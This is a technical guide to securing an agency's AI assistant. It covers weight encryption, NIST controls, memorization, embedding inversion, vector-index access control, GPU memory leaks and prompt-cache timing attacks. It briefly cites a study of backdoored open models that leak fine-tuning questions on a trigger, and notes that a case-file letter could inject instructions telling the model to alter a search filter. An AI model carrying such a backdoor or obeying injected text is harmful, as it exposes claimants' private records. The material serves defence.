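A 140 GB weight file should be encrypted in many small chunks rather than a few large messages. A program should not release decrypted data until it has checked the message's authentication tag, so it would have to hold back all of a 60 GB message until then. If the file is split into 2,087 chunks of up to 64 MiB, the program can check and release them one at a time. Each chunk needs a 16-byte tag and a 12-byte nonce, which add only 58 KB in total.

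A nonce is a value that the program uses only once with a given key. It sets the starting point of the counter, so two chunks with the same key and nonce are combined with the same stream of bytes. Anyone who has both encrypted chunks can then cancel that stream out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here C is an encrypted chunk, P is the original, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. An attacker who knows P₁ can calculate P₂. For most files the attacker is unlikely to know P₁, but fine-tuning often leaves parts of an open-weight model exactly as the developer published them, so the attacker can download it. Reusing a key and nonce can also expose the subkey that GCM uses for its tags, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025), and the attacker could then forge chunks. A draft from the IRTF, a research body for internet protocols, therefore allows a key and nonce to be used together only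 once.

For a model file, the simplest method is to generate a new data key and use the chunk numbers, 0 to 2,086, as nonces. The next version of the model needs its own key, because reusing the old one would repeat every nonce. Random nonces are better for logs, because a gateway that numbers its entries may start again from zero after a crash. With random nonces, NIST allows up to 2³² (about 4.3 billion) messages per key. The gateway writes about 10,000 log entries a day and changes the key daily, so it stays far below this limit. A public chatbot that logged a billion messages a day under one key would reach the limit in just over four days.

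Each tag authenticates one chunk but not its place in the sequence. Someone who can write to the model store could swap two chunks, or delete the last hundred, and the remaining tags would still verify. To detect this, the agency can put the model's version, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks in GCM's associated data, which is authenticated but not encrypted. When the inference server decrypts chunk 5, it supplies the expected values, and the check fails if chunk 6 is there instead. An attacker could still restore a complete older version. To detect that, the server needs to get the correct version number from a separate source, such as a signed list of approved models.

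### Why disk encryption doesn't detect changes

Disk encryption mostly uses a different mode, AES-XTS. *XTS mode revisited* (2025) lists BitLocker, VeraCrypt, Cryptsetup and self-encrypting drives among its adopters. A disk stores data in fixed-size sectors, so an encrypted sector must be the same length as the original. That leaves no room for an authentication tag, and NIST describes XTS as meant for devices where adding one isn't feasible.

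NIST (2010) acknowledges in its approval of XTS that the mode doesn't authenticate the data. Without an authentication tag, the drive can't detect altered data. If an attacker changes one 16-byte block of the encrypted model, eight weights decrypt to random numbers and the drive reports no error. The attacker can't choose the new numbers, so planting a particular behavior this way is practically impossible. But someone who copied the disk earlier can put an old block back in the same place, and it will decrypt correctly.

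This matters for SC-28(1), which requires cryptography against both disclosure and modification, even though SC-28 itself lets an organization choose between confidentiality and integrity. An agency that relies only on XTS disk encryption has therefore arguably met only the disclosure requirement, even if the drive has a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Many assessors would probably pass it anyway. The benefits agency can meet the modification requirement with GCM tags or digital signatures.

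NIST is revising its GCM and XTS standards, but in early December 2026 the old limits still applied. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) included no draft text for GCM, but it stated that the revision will drop tags shorter than 96 bits and proposed a wider variant, wGCM, which might allow 2⁶⁴ messages per key. For XTS, NIST's *XTS-AES Mode on Storage Devices* (2026) announced a draft in September, with comments due by October 16. The draft clarifies how large an encrypted unit may be and how much data one key may cover. An agency need not depend on either revision if it uses small chunks, 128-bit tags and a new key for each file.

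### From the model store to the GPUs

When the agency encrypts its model in the application layer, the inference server loads it like this:

1. The server reads the encrypted chunks from the model store over TLS.
2. It gets the readable data key from the key service.
3. It decrypts each chunk in main memory and checks the tag.
4. It copies the weights to the GPUs and erases its working copies.

The weights first become readable in step 3, and they stay readable in GPU memory for as long as the model runs. If the storage service handles encryption instead, it decrypts the weights inside the store, before they reach the inference server. The server may then save an unencrypted copy on its local disk. Some tools also decrypt the whole model into a temporary folder because the inference software expects unencrypted files. In both cases SC-28 also applies to the local disk, so a security plan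 that covers only the model store is incomplete.

*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the overhead of decryption at start-up. It extends Safetensors, a common file format for open-weight models, by giving each tensor (a block of the model's weights) its own key and nonce. The header stays readable so that software can find and load individual tensors, and a signature reveals any changes to it. The header also holds the encrypted keys and the conditions under which a key service may release the master key. Because the signed header ties each tensor's position to its key and tag, swapping two tensors would cause an error.

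They loaded Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model of about 65 GB, through two widely used Python libraries.

| Library | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Peak memory when encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 41 seconds | 95 seconds | 1.5 times as much |
| PyTorch | 1.6 seconds | 95 seconds | 3 times as much |

Decryption accounts for little of this time. For one tensor of about 300 MiB, it took 0.055 of the 0.41 seconds, and copying data between buffers took most of the rest. A better program could avoid much of that copying. The comparison also overstates the speed advantage of unencrypted files. The test machine had an ordinary hard disk, which can't deliver 65 GB in 1.6 seconds, or even in 95, so the operating system must have been holding the files in memory from earlier runs. On a first start, reading from the disk would take up most of both load times.

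Scaled up to 140 GB, the encrypted load would take about three and a half minutes, which is tolerable for a server that restarts once a month. Memory could be a bigger problem, because the three copies would take up 420 GB and two of them would be readable.

Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only part of a model so that encryption takes less time. Encrypting a tenth of the tensors in a smaller model added only about 5% to the time needed to save it. They did not test whether a thief could use the remaining nine-tenths, but this seems likely for a fine-tuned open model. The thief could replace the encrypted tensors with those from the public version and repair the result with further training, much as Brown and colleagues repaired heavily compressed models. Partial encryption is safe for the agency only if it covers every tensor that fine-tuning changed.

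### Public weights still need integrity

Anybody can download the agency's embedding model, so encrypting it would protect nothing. But if someone replaced the file, searches might stop returning certain policy passages. A tampered language model could do more harm, for instance by giving worse advice whenever a prompt mentions a particular nationality. For public weights, the agency should therefore select integrity but not confidentiality under SC-28.

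SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity, is the companion control in the moderate baseline. It requires an organization to use verification tools to detect unauthorized changes to the software, firmware and information that the organization specifies. The control can therefore cover weight files whether they are classed as software or information. NIST lists SI-7 among the candidates for its predictive-AI overlay, along with SI-7(5), which calls for an automatic response to an integrity violation. For an inference server, the obvious response is to refuse to load the model.

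The basic tool for detecting changes to a file is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file does. At 2 GB per second, hashing 140 GB takes 70 seconds. A hash published on the same web page as the model can detect a damaged download, but a competent attacker would replace both the model and the hash. A digital signature solves this because only the holder of the private key can produce it.

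The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a specification for signing models in 2025. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest, and saves the result in a separate file. The model doesn't change, so existing software can still load it. Signers can use their own keys, certificates from their organization, or short-lived certificates that a public service called Sigstore issues after they log in. The agency's own key is the natural choice for an internal model store.

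Signatures also guard against forgery by an intruder on the inference server. The server holds the key that created the GCM tags, so the intruder could alter the model and produce valid new tags. The server doesn't hold the signing key, because it needs only the public key to verify signatures, and the public key can't create them.

A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer approved, but it doesn't show whether the model was safe when the signer approved it. The server also has to verify the bytes it loads, because checking the copy in the store gives no protection if the server then loads an older copy from its local disk.

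### What a fine-tuned model remembers

A public model's weights may need confidentiality protection after fine-tuning, because language models can memorize passages from their training data. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including some with people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Later work by the same group found that larger models memorize more and that text repeated many times in the training data is much easier to extract.

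The agency's choice of an open-weight model could expose its fine-tuning data. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Tsinghua University, 2025) shows that a developer can plant a backdoor in a model before publishing it. After someone else fine-tunes the model on private data, the developer can send it a special instruction that makes it repeat questions from that data. In a practical setting, the attack recovered 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning questions word for word. It requires only the ability to query the fine-tuned model, so neither encrypting the weights nor verifying the developer's signature prevents it.

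A thief who has the weights doesn't need a backdoor to learn something. For any guess x at a passage from the training data, the thief can compare how likely the two versions of the model consider it:

score(x) = log p(x | fine-tuned model) − log p(x | public model)

A high score suggests that the fine-tuning data contained the passage or something close to it. The gateway could limit how many guesses a user makes, but not how many a thief makes on a stolen copy of the model.

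The agency can estimate the danger before it deploys the model. Carlini and colleagues proposed a test in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). The agency adds an invented record to the fine-tuning data, such as a fictitious claimant with a random nine-digit number. Afterwards it ranks all possible numbers by how likely the model considers them, and calculates

exposure = log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the true number).

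With a billion possibilities, a model that ranks the true number first has an exposure of about 30, and a model that learned nothing about the number averages around 1. A low exposure is reassuring only for records like the invented test record, because a real record that appears in twenty case decisions will be easier to extract than a test record that appears once.

Extraction from a stolen model usually recovers only a small share of its training records. But the agency can't tell in advance which claimants would be in that share, so it should give the fine-tuned weights, adapters and checkpoints the same protection as the case decisions. Replacing names and numbers with placeholders before fine-tuning would probably help more than encryption, because it also protects against people who are allowed to query the model.

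Fine-tuned weights also complicate deletion. When a case file's retention period ends, the agency can delete the file and remove its passages from the vector index, but it can't reliably remove the file's traces from the weights without retraining the model. One solution is to give each fine-tuned model an expiry date no later than that of the oldest record in its training data.

### How long to keep the logs

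An intruder who uses the application's account can read encrypted logs because that account has permission to read them. Only deleting the logs protects against this. One successful intrusion can expose about 3.1 million prompts if the agency keeps them for 30 months, or about 105,000 if it keeps them for 30 days.

By contrast, AU-11 (Audit Record Retention) requires an organization to keep audit records for a period it sets, long enough to support investigations and satisfy retention rules. The control is in all three security baselines. For many kinds of logs, a 2021 OMB memorandum set the period at 12 months in active storage and 18 more in cold storage, for the total of 30 months given above. SC-28(2) would suit the records in cold storage, since investigators rarely need them quickly.

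An audit record doesn't have to contain the prompt, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. AU-3 requires audit records to show what happened, when and where, the source, the outcome and who was involved. AU-3(3), in the privacy baseline, requires agencies to limit the personal information in these records. The agency can therefore split its log, storing prompts separately from audit records.

| Record | Contents | Kept for |
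|---|---|---|
| Audit record | Caseworker, time, model version, case number, passages retrieved, digest of the prompt | 30 months |
| Text log | Full prompt and completion | 30 days |
| Case file | Any exchange that influenced a decision | As long as the case file |

The digest lets an investigator confirm that a prompt found elsewhere is genuine. It should be keyed, because anyone could guess a short question and check the guess against an ordinary hash. The case number is included even though it is personal information, because without it the agency couldn't tell which claimants to notify after a theft that went unnoticed for months, as the 2026 thefts from inference providers did. The third row is there because federal agencies can't destroy official records until an approved schedule allows it, and an answer that helped decide someone's benefits may well be such a record.

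Thirty days is a judgment call. A shorter period makes it harder to investigate complaints that arrive weeks after a bad answer. Whatever period the agency chooses, it has to delete every copy. Destroying the month's encryption key makes the agency's own backups unreadable, but it does not remove readable traces held by a monitoring vendor.

A vendor can't always delete data on schedule. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the obligation lasted until late September. API customers with zero-data-retention agreements were unaffected because OpenAI wasn't storing their prompts. If the benefits agency uses an outside vendor, the contract should require the vendor to report any such order promptly, and the agency should send only the text the vendor needs.

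## Vector indexes

The benefits agency's index holds a million embeddings, 4.1 GB of numbers that people can't interpret. SP 800-53 doesn't mention embeddings, so the agency has to decide whether to treat them as a harmless by-product of the case notes or as the same information. That decision affects the index's impact level, its encryption and who may search it.

NIST's discussion of SC-4, the control on shared resources, extends the control to encrypted representations of information. This suggests that embeddings should be handled with at least as much care, since they aren't designed to hide the information they represent.

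### Building and searching an index

Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search*, describe a common design called an inverted file. For the agency's index, it would work like this:

1. The indexing job sends the passages to the embedding model and collects their embeddings, also called vectors.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the million vectors into about √1,000,000 = 1,000 groups of similar passages and stores each group's average, the centroid.
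3. When a question arrives, the search compares its embedding with the 1,000 centroids and picks, say, the ten nearest groups.
4. It compares the question with the roughly 10,000 vectors in those groups and returns the five nearest.

The search then makes 11,000 comparisons instead of a million. It can miss a close passage in a group it doesn't check, so engineers measure its recall, the share of the true nearest neighbors that it finds. Many products instead link each vector to its neighbors and follow the links, which is often faster.

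An index usually stores other data with each vector. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which each record has four fields: the original content, the embedding, a category label and a permanent identifier. The agency's records also have a case number, a department and a date. Anyone who copies this index can read the passages directly.

Whether text can be recovered from embeddings therefore matters mainly where vectors are sent without the text. Some customers of hosted search services send only vectors and keep the text on their own systems. The agency's own system sends the embedding of every question over the network to the index, and a monitoring tool could easily record it.

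### Recovering text from vectors

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) shows that an attacker can often recover text from its embedding. In its method, Vec2Text, one model guesses the text from the vector. The guess is then embedded, and a second model uses the difference between the two vectors to correct the wording, repeatedly if needed. For a sentence about a German glass artist, the first guess had the wrong birthday and birthplace, but the fourth correction matched the original exactly.

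The attack recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages word for word. On clinical notes of the same length, it recovered 26% exactly but got 89% of patients' full names, which were invented because the real ones had been removed. Embedding the five million training passages with OpenAI's model cost about $35 at 2023 prices. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the attack and got similar or slightly lower scores after one round of correction.

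Vec2Text requires access to the model that made the vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) removed that requirement with vec2vec, which translates vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one. It doesn't need pairs of vectors made from the same text by both models, because different models arrange similar meanings in similar patterns. An attacker can then apply ordinary inversion tools to the translated vectors.

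Vec2vec matched 92% of test texts to the right counterpart with a million vectors from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000, and only 1% with 10,000. A thief with the agency's whole index would have enough vectors. But Jha and colleagues trained on question-and-answer text from Wikipedia for both models, whereas a thief would have to train on the stolen case notes, which may not resemble any public collection.

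Four results from 2026 extend this work:

- Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, build up a sentence token by token and test candidates against the embedding model, with no training beforehand. Their comparison flatters the method, because they allowed Vec2Text only 1,000 training texts.
- Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, fills in all the words at once and doesn't query the embedding model during the attack, so a limit on queries wouldn't stop it.
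- Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, attacked indexes of scanned pages, which store about a thousand vectors per page, one for each small patch of the image.
- Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran Vec2Text on newer commercial models, with only five rounds of correction.

| Attack | Length of the text | What the attacker has | Result |
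|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, 2023 | 32 tokens | The vector and use of the embedding model | 92% recovered exactly |
| Vec2Text on an OpenAI model, 2023 | About 81 tokens | The same | 8% recovered exactly |
| vec2vec, 2025 | Whole emails | Vectors only, from an unknown model | Some content from up to 80% of 50 emails |
| Zero2Text, February 2026 | Up to 32 tokens | The vector and about 2,200 queries | Word overlap of 38 out of 100 |
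| Masked diffusion, February 2026 | 32 tokens | The vector and a model trained on 2 million embedded texts | 81.3% of tokens correct |
| Page images, October 2026 | A full page | The stored index only | 47% of words |
| Vec2Text on newer models, November 2026 | 60–80 characters | The vector and use of the embedding model | Up to 47.4% recovered exactly |

The last figure is for health-related questions embedded with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For general instructions embedded with the same model, the figure was 24.5%. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health questions easier to recover, and they warn against applying the health figure to clinical notes.

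### Length, noise and an unknown model

Long passages are much harder to recover. On the same OpenAI model, exact recovery fell from 61% at about 32 tokens to 8% at 81. The agency's 2 KB passages have about 500 tokens, and Morris and colleagues tested nothing beyond 128. But a 4,096-byte embedding is large enough to hold all of a 2 KB text, so the attack method, rather than missing information, may be what limits recovery. Caseworkers' questions, such as "Does Maria Lopez's new job affect her housing benefit?", are short enough to be well within the range where attacks succeed.

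An attacker can learn something harmful from vectors without recovering the text. Jha and colleagues compared the vectors of 8,192 patient records with those of 2,673 disease descriptions. When the same model had made both sets, the ten nearest descriptions included a correct one for 76–100% of the records, depending on the model. After translation between models from different families, the share fell to 9–36%. Finding one correct description among ten is a fairly easy target, since a record can mention several diseases. Even so, a thief who knows the model could probably sort claimants by illness from the vectors alone.

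Added noise helps, at least against attackers who haven't prepared for it. Morris and colleagues added a random amount to each of a vector's 768 numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The vector has a length of 1, and the noise has a length of about

0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28.

Adding noise to the vectors reduced search quality by only 2% and cut the reconstruction score to 13% of its original value. But the attack model had been trained on clean vectors, and training it on noisy ones might restore some accuracy. With the strongest calibrated noise that Kim and colleagues tried, word overlap on medical abstracts fell from 36 to 18. They consider such defenses insufficient, but they didn't measure how much the noise would harm search.

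Merging vectors also helps when an index stores several per text. Liu and colleagues cut word recovery from 47% to about 8% this way, and *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) found that inversion recovered no meaningful wording from merged and noisy embeddings. Storing the vectors in random order also cut word recovery to about 8%, but it was less useful because a model that restored the order could match 93.5% of the reconstructed pages to their originals.

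Keeping the embedding model's name secret adds little protection. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified the model from a list of candidates by sending unusual queries and checking which documents came back. Their attack works on systems that search public documents. The agency's model is public, and its name is probably in a configuration file next to the index.

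The index should therefore have the same confidentiality impact level as the most sensitive document in it. The stored passages are reason enough, and the rating should stay the same if they are removed, because the vectors can still expose diagnoses and short texts. The evidence for full recovery of 500-token passages is weak, but a thief can keep a stolen index until the attacks improve. An agency that wants a lower rating should leave sensitive documents out of the index.

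### Why ordinary encryption can't cover the search

A search measures which vectors are close together, but AES turns even nearly identical vectors into data with no visible resemblance. The index therefore decrypts its vectors at start-up and keeps all 4.1 GB unencrypted in memory. For an assistant that runs around the clock, encryption at rest protects removed drives, snapshots and backups, but not the copy in memory.

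Several methods also try to protect vectors during the search. Distance-preserving encryption changes the vectors but roughly keeps their order by distance. The simplest version, which *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) lists among existing defenses, multiplies every vector by a secret number s. This is very weak on its own because many models produce vectors of length 1. After multiplication, each of these vectors has length s, so anyone can measure s and divide by it.

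SAP, one of the schemes that Kermarrec and colleagues tested, multiplies each vector by a secret factor and adds fresh noise. Searches run about as fast as they do without encryption. The noise makes inversion harder, but the operator can still see which passages resemble one another and can label the groups by comparing them with public text. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) describes a scheme that hides the distances between stored vectors and preserves only those between a question and each stored vector.

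Search results can expose similar information. Zhang and colleagues studied an operator who sees only the identifiers of the records that each query returns. For records j and k, they calculate

similarity = (queries that returned both) / (queries that returned either).

If three queries returned at least one of the two records, and two of those returned both, the similarity is 2/3. An attacker can group records with high similarity and name the groups using a few known labels. With labels for 1% of records, the attack assigned the right category to 84.3% of records in one dataset and 27.8% in the hardest of the four. For claimants' records, the categories could be illnesses.

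Other schemes compute on encrypted data. In EMVP and BNTM, the operator sees which group each query goes to, but not the query or the vectors. Tiptoe hides the group too, by processing the entire collection for every query. It seems safer to assume that Tiptoe protects only the query. Kermarrec and colleagues write that it also hides the vectors' contents, but in the procedure they describe, the server multiplies the encrypted query by the unencrypted collection.

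Fully homomorphic encryption, which allows general computation on encrypted data, used to be far too slow for large collections. Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026), in *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, searched a billion vectors in 2.3 seconds per query. Their stated guarantee covers the query but not the stored vectors. In *PRAG* (2026), the client also encrypts the vectors, and the server builds its index from the encrypted versions. Some designs are still computationally demanding, which is why *GoldenRetriever* (2026) used small sets of candidate documents in its tests.

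The last option is to run an ordinary search inside a trusted execution environment, which is memory that the host's own software can't read.

| Method | What it hides from the operator | Speed | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP | Exact vectors, but not which ones are similar | About the same as unencrypted search | Grows with the noise |
| EMVP | Vectors, questions and scores | A quarter of the throughput | Mostly from skipping groups, as in ordinary search |
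| BNTM | The same, and the client can detect false results | Answers take 22 times as long | The same |
| Tiptoe | The question and its group | 190 times the cost per question | The same |
| Homomorphic search of a billion vectors | The question | 2.3 seconds per question | Recall of 90.45%, against 90.6% unencrypted |
| Trusted execution environment | Everything in the protected memory | Usually close to ordinary search | None |

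These comparisons make the encrypted schemes look somewhat faster than they are. EMVP, BNTM and Tiptoe can't use the faster linked indexes, so Kermarrec and colleagues ran the unencrypted search without them too. They also tested Tiptoe on only 100,000 passages, and the computation it requires grows with the collection.

EMVP would be fast enough for the benefits agency. It answered 12 questions per second on 8.8 million passages, and at that rate the agency's 5,000 daily questions would take about seven minutes.

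SC-13 is a bigger obstacle, because federal agencies need approved algorithms in validated modules. NIST has approved none of these searchable schemes, nor CKKS, the homomorphic scheme in *PRAG*, so no laboratory can validate them for this purpose. Tiptoe relies on a mathematical problem related to the one behind ML-KEM, but NIST's approval of ML-KEM does not extend to other schemes built on similar mathematics. An agency can still use such a scheme as an extra layer. For compliance, it needs validated AES on the disk and validated TLS on the network, and it should treat the vectors as unencrypted during the search.

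A trusted execution environment fits SC-13 better, because the index can use validated modules for its files and connections. The processor's memory encryption needs a separate check. A trusted execution environment is the best choice for an agency that rents its index from a cloud provider. The benefits agency runs its own index, so hiding vectors from the operator would mean hiding them from its own administrators. The agency has a more urgent need to control which caseworkers can search which records.

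### Two departments in one index

Suppose 200,000 of the million passages come from policy manuals, which everyone may read. Another 500,000 come from housing case notes and 300,000 from disability case notes, and each department may read only its own case notes.

AC-3 (Access Enforcement) requires the system to enforce approved authorizations for access to information. SC-4 also applies because the two departments share the system. The agency can meet both controls with separate indexes or one filtered index, but the two designs fail in different ways.

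If the agency uses separate indexes, it builds three, of about 0.8, 2.0 and 1.2 GB, each with its own key. The application searches the policy and housing indexes for a housing caseworker's question and merges the two lists of results by distance, which works because the same model made all the vectors. For AC-3, the agency has to give each department's search account access to the right indexes and keys. For SC-4, it should run each index as a separate process, because one process with all three keys would have every department's vectors readable in its memory.

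In a shared index, every record has a department label, and each search includes a filter such as "housing or policy". AC-3 depends on every search including the correct filter. If the application connects through one account that can read everything, a single forgotten filter exposes 300,000 disability notes. The index should build the filter from the caseworker's verified login. The language model should never write it, because a letter in the case file could contain instructions to change the filter.

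Access filtering can also leak information if it happens after ranking. Suppose the index finds the five nearest passages and then removes the forbidden ones. If four are disability notes, the housing caseworker gets one passage instead of five. She could search for a claimant's name with one illness after another, and a drop in the number of results could reveal which illness the notes mention. Filtering before ranking prevents this because the index then ranks only the passages she is allowed to see.

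SC-4 is harder to meet with a shared index, because both departments' vectors share the same memory and many systems cache recent search results. If the cache key contains only the question, a housing caseworker could receive results meant for a disability caseworker, so the key has to include the filter too.

The agency could also try to separate departments inside one index by applying a different secret transformation to each department's vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) warns that an attacker can learn a fixed transformation from pairs of original and transformed vectors. If the transformation is a rotation and each vector has 1,024 numbers, 1,024 independent pairs are enough to determine it. An insider who can add documents and read the stored vectors could collect those pairs in an afternoon.

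Separate indexes are better for two departments. They use no more memory for vectors than a shared index, and a forgotten filter can't expose the other department's notes. Filters become necessary when permissions are finer, for example when a caseworker isn't allowed to see relatives' files, because nobody would maintain an index for every such rule. The agency can give each department its own index and filter within it.

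An assessor can test either design by adding an invented passage to the disability notes and searching for its exact text from a housing account. The passage should not appear, and the number of results should be the same as before the assessor added it.

### Deleting a document

When the agency deletes a case file, its passages stay in the index until somebody removes them. An 80 KB file has about 40 passages, and the indexing job can find them only if each record includes the document's identifier. SI-12(3), Information Disposal, which is in the privacy baseline, requires the agency to destroy information after its retention period, using techniques the agency specifies. Those techniques should cover the index as well as the case database.

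Many vector databases mark a record as deleted, leave it out of search results and reclaim the space later, so the vector and text can remain on disk for some time. The agency should find out when this cleanup runs and set a maximum delay. Searching for the deleted text confirms only that the record no longer appears in results, so the assessor should also look for it in the database's files after the cleanup. The group's centroid still reflects the deleted passage as one of about 1,000 vectors in an average, which is probably too little to matter.

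Restoring a backup brings back everything the agency has deleted since the backup was made. The agency therefore needs a separately stored list of deleted document identifiers, which it uses to repeat the deletions after every restore, before anyone can search. Destroying an encryption key is unsuitable for deleting a single case file, because the key also covers many records that the agency must keep.

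A simpler approach is to keep few backups of the index, since the agency can rebuild it from the source documents. Embedding a million passages of 500 tokens each again takes about seven hours at an assumed 20,000 tokens per second. A rebuilt index contains only documents that still exist, so a periodic rebuild also removes passages that earlier deletions missed.

### Databases open to the internet

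Several popular vector databases accept requests without a login unless the operator turns authentication on. If such a server is reachable from the internet, as DeepSeek's log database was, anyone who finds it can read any text stored beside the vectors and doesn't need an inversion attack to recover it. If the server also accepts changes, they can add false passages or delete real ones.

The agency's firewall rules let only the application server and the indexing job reach the index. The index should also require authentication, with a read-only account for searches, in case someone changes a firewall rule by mistake.

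The agency could also keep only vectors and identifiers in the index, not the passages themselves. The application would then fetch the five passages from the case database, which checks the caseworker's permissions again under AC-3. This adds a short delay to each question. However, an intruder who reaches only the index would have to reconstruct 500-token passages from their vectors, which no published attack has done reliably.

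## Data in memory during inference

A GPU needs the prompt and the weights in readable form to compute an answer. Homomorphic encryption is not yet fast enough for inference at this scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Even if the benefits agency encrypts every connection under SC-8 and every disk under SC-28, the prompts, KV caches and 140 GB of weights remain readable in the inference server's memory. Anyone who controls that server's operating system can copy them.

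### What SC-4 and SC-39 require

Operating systems usually meet SC-39, Process Isolation, by giving each program its own address space, so that one program can't read or change another's memory. SC-39(1) adds hardware separation, and NIST's examples include hardware memory management, which any server processor has. Keeping programs apart this way doesn't require encryption, and the operating system can still read every program's memory.

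SC-4, Information in Shared System Resources, mainly concerns data that one user leaves in memory the system later gives to another. Clearing the memory before reassigning it is enough, so SC-4 doesn't require encryption. Encrypting the leftover data without clearing it might not satisfy the control, which also covers encrypted representations of information.

NIST excludes components that have only a single user or role from SC-4. The agency's inference server probably does not qualify for this exclusion, even if the gateway is counted as its only user, because SC-4 also covers processes that act on behalf of users, and the gateway acts for every caseworker.

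### Leftover data in GPU memory

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) describes a leak that fits SC-4 almost exactly. GPUs have a small, fast local memory that programs use as scratch space, and some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear it between programs. Another program on the same machine could read the leftover data with fewer than ten lines of GPU code, usually without special privileges.

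The security company demonstrated the attack on an AMD graphics card running a model with seven billion weights:

1. The attacker's program repeatedly copies the local memory. Each copy yields about 5.5 MB, which adds up to 181 MB over one query.
2. The copies contain enough of the weights to identify which public model the victim is running, so the attacker downloads the same model.
3. The program watches for the input to the model's last layer, a list of numbers that takes up only about 4 KB and fits entirely in local memory.
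4. The attacker runs the last layer on that input and gets the victim's next token.

The stolen text had some repeated, missing and wrong words but was easy to follow. Trail of Bits had simplified the demonstration by replacing one of the inference software's multiplication routines with a more typical one. It says attacking the original routine is possible but more complex.

Fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily protect the agency. If the agency trained only an adapter for two matrices in each layer, as in the earlier example, the last layer would be the same as in the public model.

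Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs were not affected. Apple confirmed fixes in its newer processors, and Qualcomm and Imagination released patches. AMD's fix is a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them, according to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*. An agency with AMD GPUs should check that this mode is on.

An operating system could pass an SC-39 assessment even if the GPU leaks data, because separate address spaces in main memory don't protect the GPU's local memory. A better test is to have a program under one account fill that local memory with a known number and then have a program under another account look for it. The agency's risk is greatest if developers run experiments on the GPUs that run the assistant.

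### Prompt caches that several users share

When an inference server keeps the KV cache of a prompt, the next prompt with the same beginning gets its first token sooner. If users share the cache, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for this at 17 providers in September and October 2024. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical and timed the first token. For comparison, the researchers also timed entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and calculated the largest gap between the two distributions:

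D = max over t of [share of suspected cache hits faster than t − share of misses faster than t]

They counted a provider as caching only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

Gu and colleagues found that eight of the 17 providers they tested cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all their customers. The seven included OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, which each did so for an embedding model. Anthropic and OpenAI shared their chat models' caches only within a customer's organization, which matched their documentation. Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organizations.

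It is less clear how much an attacker can learn this way. Gu and colleagues could not extract unknown prompts in practice. One wrong token breaks the match, and each guess is added to the cache, so the attacker can't easily repeat a measurement. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) cites three published attacks with success rates of up to 100% against unprotected vLLM and SGLang, another inference server. But Gu and colleagues note that one of the three ran without network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and needed over 200 measurements per token. They consider it easier to attack known templates with blanks for personal details, and benefit applications often follow such templates.

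Sun and Xiao (2026) report in *Isonomy* that providers have since limited sharing to a single account. They argue that this limit is too broad, because agents send requests that nobody reviews, resellers put many customers behind one account, and attackers steal credentials. The limit also would not separate the agency's caseworkers from one another if the gateway sent all their prompts to a provider under one account.

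A match has to be unbroken from the first token, and in the agency's prompts the retrieved passages come before the question. A caseworker who asks about a claimant could therefore get a faster answer if a colleague's recent question retrieved the same passages in the same order. The speed difference is usually harmless, but during a fraud investigation it could reveal that someone else is looking into the claimant.

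The agency can prevent this with a salt, a secret value that differs for each user or department. The server identifies each block of a cached prompt by a hash that depends on all the blocks before it:

h₁ = H(salt, block 1), h₂ = H(h₁, block 2), and so on.

Two users with different salts never get the same hashes, so they never share a cached block. Gu and colleagues expect per-user caches to keep much of the speed benefit, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. But in workloads where users do share long beginnings, Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that isolation raised the median wait for the first token by roughly 45% on a model with 14 billion weights. Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts start to differ, and estimates that this keeps 93% of the benefit. The agency's prompts start to differ right after the standing instructions,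 which are the same for everyone.

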